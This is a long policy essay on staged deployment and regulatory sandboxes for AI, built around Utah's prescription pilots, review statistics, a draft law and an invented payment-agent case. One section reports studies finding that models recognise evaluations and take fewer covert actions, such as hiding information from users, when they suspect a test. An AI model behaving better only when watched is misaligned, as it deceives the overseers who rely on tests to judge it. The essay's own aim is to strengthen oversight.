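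Repeat attempts weaken the first stage further. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, and the state's summary has no rule about trying again. If Legion could start over with 250 new requests each time, a system with a true rate of 97% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Counting all requests since launch would solve this, unless Legion had made real changes to the system in between.

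Doctronic would not pass at either of its published agreement rates. A rate of 91% means 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 requests, and a system with that true rate would pass about one time in a million. Even the more favorable rate of 97%, which includes second opinions on disputed cases, means seven or eight.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Doctronic's 91% covers only the renewals its system recommended. If overcautious escalations counted as disagreements, its rate would drop to about 85%. Legion may well do better, because its patients must be stable and its list of drugs is much shorter. But if escalations don't count, Legion could also raise its rate by escalating every case that looks slightly difficult. That would be safe, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the service.

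### What a 10% sample catches

Once Legion has passed both stages, most renewals will get no human review. If reviewers check a random 10%, each harmful renewal has a 90% chance of going unchecked, and the chance that *k* harmful renewals all go unchecked is 0.9ᵏ.

| Harmful renewals | All missed by a 10% sample | All missed by a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
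| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% |

A reviewer has a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful renewal only if there are at least 29 of them with a 10% sample, or 59 with a 5% sample. Even with 29 and a 10% sample, the reviewer may see a single odd case and not realise that there are 28 more.

Random samples are good for estimating how often common mistakes happen. For rare ones, it would be better to add checks where harm is most likely, such as for patients who have recently changed dose. TechRepublic reports that Legion's agreement also provides for audits after incidents. These are sensible but depend on somebody reporting the incident.

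### Reviewers who go along with the machine

The arithmetic so far depends on physicians objecting to the bad recommendations they see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

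When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists would have made some of these mistakes without any suggestion, since they got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the suggestion was correct, but that error rate is too low to explain the whole drop.

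Suppose Legion's AI makes the wrong recommendation in 5% of requests, and reviewers accept all its correct ones. If the reviewers catch every error, the AI has about a 0.5% chance of passing the first stage. If they catch 46% of the errors, as the most experienced radiologists did, its chance rises to 32%. If they catch 20%, it rises to 89%. The AI's error rate is the same in all three cases, so less careful review would let it work without reviewers sooner.

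Fatigue can have the same effect. A physician who has approved 60 renewals in an evening may barely read the next one. Reviewers who work for the company, as Doctronic's do, also know that every objection delays the launch of its main product.

A very strict pass mark may make this worse. If two careful doctors would agree on only 95% of renewals, an AI as good as either of them would almost always fail the first stage, unless its reviewers decided doubtful cases in its favor.

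There are two fairly inexpensive ways to measure deference. The company could have physicians decide a random share of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. Or the state could add invented requests with a known error, such as a patient who mentions a new pregnancy halfway through the conversation, and count how many the reviewers catch. That count would also help in interpreting the monthly samples. If reviewers catch only 46% of the errors they look at, there would have to be 64 harmful renewals, instead of 29, for a 10% sample to have a 95% chance of revealing one.

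### Agreement and the patient's health

A careful reviewer can still agree with the AI when both have missed that a patient is getting worse. Nau's example in Drug Topics is lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, but Doctronic's system can't. If the drug has stopped working and the patient feels fine, the AI and the reviewing physician will probably both approve the renewal, and the company will record it as a success.

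Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm. A physician's request for a recent blood test counts as a disagreement with the AI even if the result is normal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lists seven benchmarks. They cover how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree, whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, how satisfied customers are and how long a renewal takes. None measures patients' health, though the agreement also provides for a yearly review that includes "clinical outcomes".

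Better measures exist for many of the drugs. For lisinopril, the state could compare patients' blood pressure six months later with that of similar patients who renewed through their own doctor. For antidepressants, it could compare how many people stop taking the drug or go to hospital. These comparisons take longer and need access to medical records, but the state would learn more from a few hundred blood pressure readings than from the same number of agreements.

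### Who takes part and what gets published

Companies volunteer for these programmes, and those with weak products have good reason to stay away. Regulators then choose among the volunteers. Britain's medicines regulator took 12 of about 90 applicants in its first two rounds, and a Hong Kong regulator took 15 of more than 40 proposals in its first. It isn't always obvious which way this selection biases the results, because the Hong Kong regulator preferred novel and complex proposals, which may fail more often than simple ones. The results describe only the selected products, and testing those products on ten times as many patients would not make the results apply to the rest of the market.

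Participants also supply most of the data, and may have a say in what they report. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement", with safety data first and economic and public health outcomes later. That order is reasonable, but a company that can renegotiate what it reports during a test could in principle drop a measure that makes it look bad. Self-reporting can fail even when the law requires it, as Cruise's silence about its worst accident shows.

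The public may never hear of poor results. Suppose 20 companies each test a system with a true agreement rate of 97% on 250 cases. By luck alone, two or three of them will score above 98%. If only those companies publish, readers will see two or three systems that look excellent and won't know about the other 17 or 18. Larger tests would make lucky scores rarer, but poor results could still go unpublished.

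Medicine has dealt with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register many trials, and the outcomes they plan to measure, before they begin. Utah lists a "clinical trial framework" among the models it might adopt for medical AI in the long run. TechRepublic notes that *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello's commentary on the Doctronic pilot, called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance.

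### What researchers have measured

Research on sandbox outcomes has concentrated on money. The best-known study is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper on the sandbox that Britain's FCA opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that entry gave investors more information about a firm and reduced its regulatory costs and uncertainty.

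This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies raise money, but not that their products were safe, because investors could respond to a firm's admission long before anyone knew how its customers fared. The FCA's own 2017 review doesn't establish safety either. It reported that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, which could mean that the products were good or that the tests were easy. A study of safety would compare complaints, compensation or enforcement action between sandbox firms and similar firms outside, and there seems to be no such study for AI products.

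Legion's case shows that a company can attract funding before its test has produced any evidence. According to Constantin, Legion announced its $17 million investment and its Utah pilot on the same day, before its AI had renewed any prescriptions there. The investors may have cared more about the company's existing clinic in Texas, which has treated nearly 10,000 patients. Still, Utah seems to recognise that companies can use its agreements to promote themselves, since Doctronic's contract forbids the company to mention the agreement in advertising without written permission.

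### The case for small tests anyway

Defenders of these programmes can reply that nobody set them up to prove safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that an agreement is not an endorsement and is meant to collect data on AI's real-world effects before the state makes permanent changes to its laws. A few hundred cases can be plenty for that purpose. Utah did not need 30,000 patients for two decisions it has already had to make: whether an AI needs a patient's medical file and what a company may put in its terms of service.

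Small tests are also much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A visible fault that affects 1.2% of cases has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 250 cases. If Legion's AI regularly misread the dose on one common type of label, its reviewers would probably find out within weeks.

This reply justifies running a small test, but not using the result to remove prior review. Utah could learn most of what it wants to know about liability, records and pharmacists while physicians still approve every renewal. If it lets the AI act alone after 250 requests, it could at least publish the rate of serious error that those requests cannot rule out, so that patients know what risk they are accepting for a faster refill.

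## Whether staged deployment can govern more autonomous agents

Staged deployment can probably govern an AI agent that does one job with a short list of permitted actions, as long as someone can undo its mistakes. It looks much weaker for a general assistant with access to a person's email, files and bank account, because the assistant can do harm in ways that no stage of the test covered. Utah has gone furthest in applying staged deployment to clinical systems that act on their own. In October 2026 it announced a pilot of an AI system that writes first-time prescriptions. In November its AI office posted a draft law that would keep clinical AI in the sandbox if it acts before a clinician has properly reviewed its output.

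### The case for moving in stages

A regulator that must either ban or allow an AI system has to decide when it knows least about the system. Staged deployment lets the regulator grant limited permission first and expand it as evidence arrives. If the system turns out to be faulty, few people are using it at the time.

Lawmakers can also wait for experience before they write permanent rules. *Policy Work*, from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, explains that the office reports its findings to a legislative committee by 30 November each year and uses them to set the terms of later agreements. Its study of mental health chatbots helped shape a 2025 law that protects their users' data. However, the office credits research and conversations with interested parties for that law, so the law is only weak evidence that live tests lead to better rules.

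Some agreements do test a specific legal question. Dentacor, a Utah dental company, is testing a protocol in which hygienists use an AI tool that reads X-rays to make certain diagnoses without a dentist. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) the state's hypothesis is that such tools are now good enough to move some of this work from dentists to hygienists. If the hygienists do badly, the state can leave the law as it is.

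The cap on harm is less reliable than the other two benefits. A limit of 100 patients restricts how many people a fault can reach, but not how badly it hurts each of them. For software agents, the number of users can be almost irrelevant, because one agent with access to a company's payroll could do more damage than 1,000 agents that renew library books.

### Utah's October agreements

Nolla Health's AI system can start a treatment in its pilot, whereas Doctronic's can only renew one. An adult in Utah pays $4.99 a month, proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system produces an acne treatment plan in 10–15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne. Patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

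The published accounts of the review stages differ. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) quotes the company's description, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives another.

| Stage | Patients | Review according to Nolla | Review according to ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | A physician approves every prescription |
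| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| 3 | No figure given | A physician checks 10% each month, and every escalation or side effect | A physician reviews a sample, weekly |

If Nolla describes the first stage accurately, that stage improves on Doctronic's pilot, where a second physician saw only the disputed cases. It would let the state measure how often physicians disagree with each other about ordinary cases.

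To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion Health's, and Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass the first stage about four times in five. Even if none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 3%.

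These odds are tolerable for acne creams. The choice of drug protects patients more than the stages do, so Nolla's plans to expand matter. Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like to include patients from the age of 13. He also sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and flu, and the company is exploring birth control. A good result with acne cream would be very weak evidence about contraceptive pills, whose main risks don't show up in a photograph of the face. The state would need to start again at the first stage for each new kind of treatment.

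At the same time, Utah announced other agreements with August AI, a health app that will authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness, which will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that both pilots, like Nolla's, could eventually run without human review. Two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

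The state also brought in outside evaluators, which addresses one of the main criticisms of Doctronic's pilot. The evaluators will need more than the companies' monthly reports, which Boyd told KSL include the number of patients and "any outcomes they've observed".

### The draft law

On 24 November the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. They call it "not set in stone", and it has no bill number yet. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft, which sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides.

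| Class | What the system does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with jobs such as writing notes or proposing a diagnosis, but does nothing clinical until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision" | In ordinary practice |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only in the sandbox |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Only in the sandbox |

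The boundaries depend on what counts as meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices that companies might otherwise call review:

- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output after it has reached the patient
- making sure that the software worked or that nobody left a form unfinished, without judging the output itself
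- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one in front of them

The fifth exclusion is the most useful part of the draft. Without it, a company could have a doctor approve 400 prescriptions an evening and still call its system assistive. The exclusion will be hard to enforce unless the state also sets a figure, such as a maximum number of cases an hour. But even a vague rule gives an auditor a reason to ask how long each approval took.

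Under these definitions, Doctronic's first phase can count as assistive if its physicians have enough time and information, but its later phases can't because review would come too late.

The liability rules also depend on how much a human decided. A clinician who acts on a wrong output is presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient can overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer.

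When a system acts before review, the law would treat whoever controls it as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. This would include the developer and anyone who can in practice configure, direct or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. No sandbox agreement could waive this liability. That would settle much of the dispute over Doctronic's terms of service and give developers a financial reason to find faults before a regulator does.

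The protection for clinicians may not make them more willing to overrule the AI. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. That share dropped to 48.8% when participants heard that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who expects juries to think this way has a reason to go along with a warning they doubt. Doing so would raise the agreement rate, which Utah uses as a reason to reduce review.

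The draft also leaves unclear what happens to a directive or autonomous system that does well. Utah's sandbox agreements can last at most three years, including extensions. If these systems may operate only under such agreements, a successful company will have to stop operating its system when its time runs out, unless the legislature creates a permanent permission first. California's scheme for driverless cars has a commercial permit as its final stage, but Utah's has no equivalent. Leaving it out makes sense as a precaution while there is little evidence, but over time the state will face pressure to treat a temporary test as the normal way to run a business.

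### What is different about agents

The AI office is also studying agents that book, buy, file, negotiate and move money for people. In *Policy Work* it argues that the law has already dealt with questions such as who authorised an act and who is bound if the agent gets it wrong, so "the novelty is the speed and the scale". This seems about right for deciding who pays for a mistake, but it is too optimistic about testing, where agents create several new problems.

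The first problem is how many different things an agent can do. Nolla's system picks a treatment from a menu, and a tester can check every option. Suppose an office agent has 20 tools, such as ones for opening a file or sending an email, and uses five in a row. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, not counting differences in what it writes in the email. If it completes 1,000 test tasks safely, the company has learned only about those tasks and similar ones.

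The best reply is to limit what the agent can do, so that fewer of its possible mistakes matter. If a bank's software blocks any payment to an account outside an approved list, the bank can worry less about forged invoices fooling the agent. Such limits hold however the model behaves. But individually harmless permissions can still cause harm in combination. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, an agent that could read meeting notes and send email had all the access it needed to reveal a possible lawsuit to the other side. Very tight limits also remove most of the reason to use a general agent.

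### Updates in the middle of a test

Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight. If its supplier replaced the underlying model every two months, the company could never complete both stages on one version. Evidence about the old model would still be of some use, but it might not reveal problems introduced by the new one. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a single software release after 100 million miles of driving.

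A company can keep the same version throughout the test and run any replacement on a stored set of past cases before it goes live. The state can then send the system back to an earlier stage for a short period. NHS England's change plan in Britain's Airlock works partly this way, since a new version that fails its checks cannot go ahead. However, a company that keeps the same version may have to run a model with a known security weakness while it tests the repair.

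Utah's draft would at least make updates visible by requiring hospitals to record in writing which version of each tool is running, on which patients, and who is told when it fails. Hospitals might find this harder from 28 December, when, according to Nonalgorithmic, certified health record systems will no longer have to include an explanation of how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform.

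### More actions than people can check

Reviewing every action in advance works for a system that renews a few prescriptions a day. It becomes very expensive for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, and a tired reviewer may approve almost everything. Under Utah's draft, a company that wants to leave the sandbox cannot solve these problems by reviewing only a sample of actions or by letting actions proceed unless someone objects.

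Companies can respond by using people's time more selectively. Software checks every action against fixed limits, the agent must ask before doing anything unusual, and reviewers see the riskiest cases along with a random sample. A full log lets them reconstruct what happened, but only if it records the right information. Penda Health, for example, could not tell whether a clinician had seen the warnings about a dying infant.

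Delays and refunds limit the harm from an agent's mistakes. A bank can hold a payment overnight or recall it, but nobody can recall a confidential email after the recipient has read it. Human approval should therefore depend on whether someone can reverse the action. A cheap but irreversible step may need approval more than an expensive payment that the bank can cancel.

### Agents that deal with other agents

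A staged test usually covers one company's product, and that product still deals largely with people. That may change as more companies use agents. Suppose a savings agent moves a customer's money whenever another bank offers a better rate. In a test with 500 customers, the transfers are too small for anyone to notice. If 200,000 customers later use the agent and each has £5,000 in savings, one change in rates could move £1 billion out of a bank in an afternoon, even if every individual transfer is correct.

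Suppliers' agents may also learn to exploit customers' agents. If a phone company's billing agent found that one bank's agent never disputes charges below £3, it could add a charge below that amount to every bill.

Regulators have weaker responses to this problem. A regulator can limit how many agents a company runs and how quickly they act, much as California can limit the size of a driverless fleet. It can also ask companies to simulate large numbers of agents together, although the simulation will contain only the strategies that its designers anticipate or its models generate. Neither measure lets the regulator predict what another company will release next month. It would have to monitor the whole market, which a sandbox agreement with one firm doesn't allow.

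### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they behave better when they think they are. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

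*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The study, by OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, measured covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Special training reduced these from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, but the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they suspected a test and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

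Both studies used models from 2025, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at spotting a test. In Baek and colleagues' 2026 experiment, some agents also behaved as though they knew their office was a simulation.

Supervised live tests have an advantage over laboratory tests because the customers and money are real, but an agent may still be able to tell that it is being watched. An agent that has to request approval for each payment has good evidence that someone is looking, and it loses that evidence at the next stage. A company can reduce the difference by giving the agent the same instructions and the same "submit" step at every stage, so that only the bank knows whether a person will check. It should then compare the agent's behaviour before and after each move. A sudden change in how often the agent escalates would be a good reason to return it to the previous stage,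 whatever the cause.

### Licences, guidance and company-run releases

The physician Eric Bressman has proposed that AI, like doctors, should have to qualify before it practises, and the State of Utah lists a version of this among its long-term options. In Utah's version, the federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor its "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline it afterwards. In other slides, about gaps in the rules, the state sums up the licensing model as defined scope, competency and supervised deployment, and complains that there is no clear boundary between a pilot, a deployment and an experiment.

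A licence would set the same test for every company, whereas Utah now negotiates pass marks one agreement at a time, and a system that passed could stay in use. But an updated model is more like a new candidate than a doctor who has already qualified. Each licence also covers one profession, and an agent that handles someone's appointments, bills and insurance claims doesn't fit into one.

Singapore has chosen guidance that applies across professions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, define the points at which a human must approve its actions, test the agent, and control which services it can reach. The authority reasons that agents can change things, such as a customer database, and that people come to over-trust a system that has been reliable.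 The guidance deals well with the open-ended range of actions agents can take, but it is voluntary, and a company can follow it without any regulator seeing the results.

AI developers also stage their own releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. It restricted access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

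This kind of staging covers a risk that Utah's AI office or a financial regulator would never see, because the danger lay in the model itself rather than in one use of it. A company can also act within days. The weakness is that Anthropic chose the first users, set the conditions and decided when to move on, and it stood to earn money from the general release. Two months may have been long enough for the selected organisations to repair their most important systems, but outsiders had no agreed measure for judging this. A regulator could keep the speed and add some accountability by requiring developers to publish their conditions before the first stage.

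### Too early or too slow

Some critics think a product should be approved before it is used on patients. Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Utah can't waive federal rules, so Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA needed to review it first. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

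The argument for requiring approval before deployment is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, because the first patient faces the full risk however small the pilot is. The argument against it is that paperwork would not have shown how many people abandon a renewal halfway. Approval and live testing can be combined, as they are for new drugs, where regulators approve a trial before it starts and the product after it ends. Utah already does some review before a trial. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sends proposals to external reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and it asks makers of generative AI for the list of attacks they tried on their own product. It could also publish those reviews before the first patient enrols.

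Others find the process too cautious. Boyd himself points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American think tank, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do. The institute wants to base decisions on safety data rather than "professional turf wars", and to give investors certainty. It notes that medicine has often advanced through supervised practice, as with nurse practitioners. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft from a group that circulates model laws to state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of health care provider and set up a sandbox with faster ethical review. A draft bill in Congress from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, test paying for AI that performs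 a clinical function by itself.

Delay does hurt people, and professional bodies do sometimes protect their members' income. But staged deployment depends on reducing permission when the evidence is bad, and the bill's supermajority rule would make permission harder to reduce than to expand.

### A payment agent in four stages

The FCA is supervising tests of agentic payments but has published no results, so the following case is invented. A bank wants an agent to read customers' household bills and pay them. Each customer gets about six bills a month. The agent can pay only companies on an approved list, all of which have agreed to return mistaken payments. From the second stage, bank software that the agent can't change blocks any payment above £150 and any that would take a customer's total for the week above £300.

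| Stage | Who takes part | What people check | Pass mark | Stop and go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | 5,000 real bills, which customers pay as usual | Every proposed payment | At most 25 wrong | The agent tries to use a tool it wasn't given |
| 2. Prior review | 500 customers for a month | Every payment, before it leaves | At most 9 wrong proposals in 3,000, and staff catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors | The bank can't recover a wrong payment |
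| 3. Later review of every payment | 500 customers for three months | Every payment, by the next day | At most 9 wrong payments in 9,000 | Five are wrong in one day |
| 4. Sampled review | 2,000 customers, doubling monthly to 16,000 | A random 5%, every complaint and every unusual bill | None, as monitoring continues | Five are wrong in one day's sample, or staff fall a day behind |

The regulator approves each move to a new stage in writing, and the bank pays for every mistake. The planted errors in the second stage test whether staff catch bad payments. If staff miss too many, their approval of the other payments is little evidence that those payments were correct, and the agent stays in that stage.

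At the third stage, the weekly limit of £300 for each of the 500 customers caps their total exposure at £150,000, which the bank sets aside. At 16,000 customers the cap is £4.8 million, so the agent can put 32 times as much money at risk even though the limit for each customer hasn't changed. The bank therefore doubles the number of customers each month instead of admitting everyone at once.

Suppose that in the second month of the third stage, a fraudster emails some customers a fake water bill with new bank details. The agent accepts the bill, but the bank's software refuses to pay an account that isn't on the list. Nobody loses money, but the bank still counts each attempt against the pass mark because the agent was fooled.

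Then the supplier updates the model. The new version mistakes reminder letters for new bills and pays some bills twice. The bank handles about 100 payments a day, and the next morning staff find seven duplicates. That meets the stop condition, so the agent goes back to prior review. If the average bill is £70, the bank has £490 to recover.

The bank should have run the new version on its 5,000 stored bills first, which would have taken minutes. It now adds several hundred reminder letters to that set, makes the supplier give notice of updates, and requires each new version to pass a test on the stored set and a week of prior review. The three-month third stage starts again.

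By the fourth stage, the agent makes up to 96,000 payments a month. Checking them all at one minute each would take 1,600 hours, or about 11 full-time staff, while checking the 5% sample takes 80 hours. A cautious regulator could reasonably insist on full checking for a while. With two million customers, full checking would take more than 1,300 staff, and the bank would have to rely on sampling, complaints and the limits in its software.

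One fault could pass through all four stages. If the phone company adds a £2 fee to every bill, the agent will pay the amount billed, the reviewer will see that the payment matches the bill, and both will record the payment as correct. The bank could flag any bill more than 10% higher than the customer's last one, but this check would miss a £2 increase on a £40 bill, which is only 5%.
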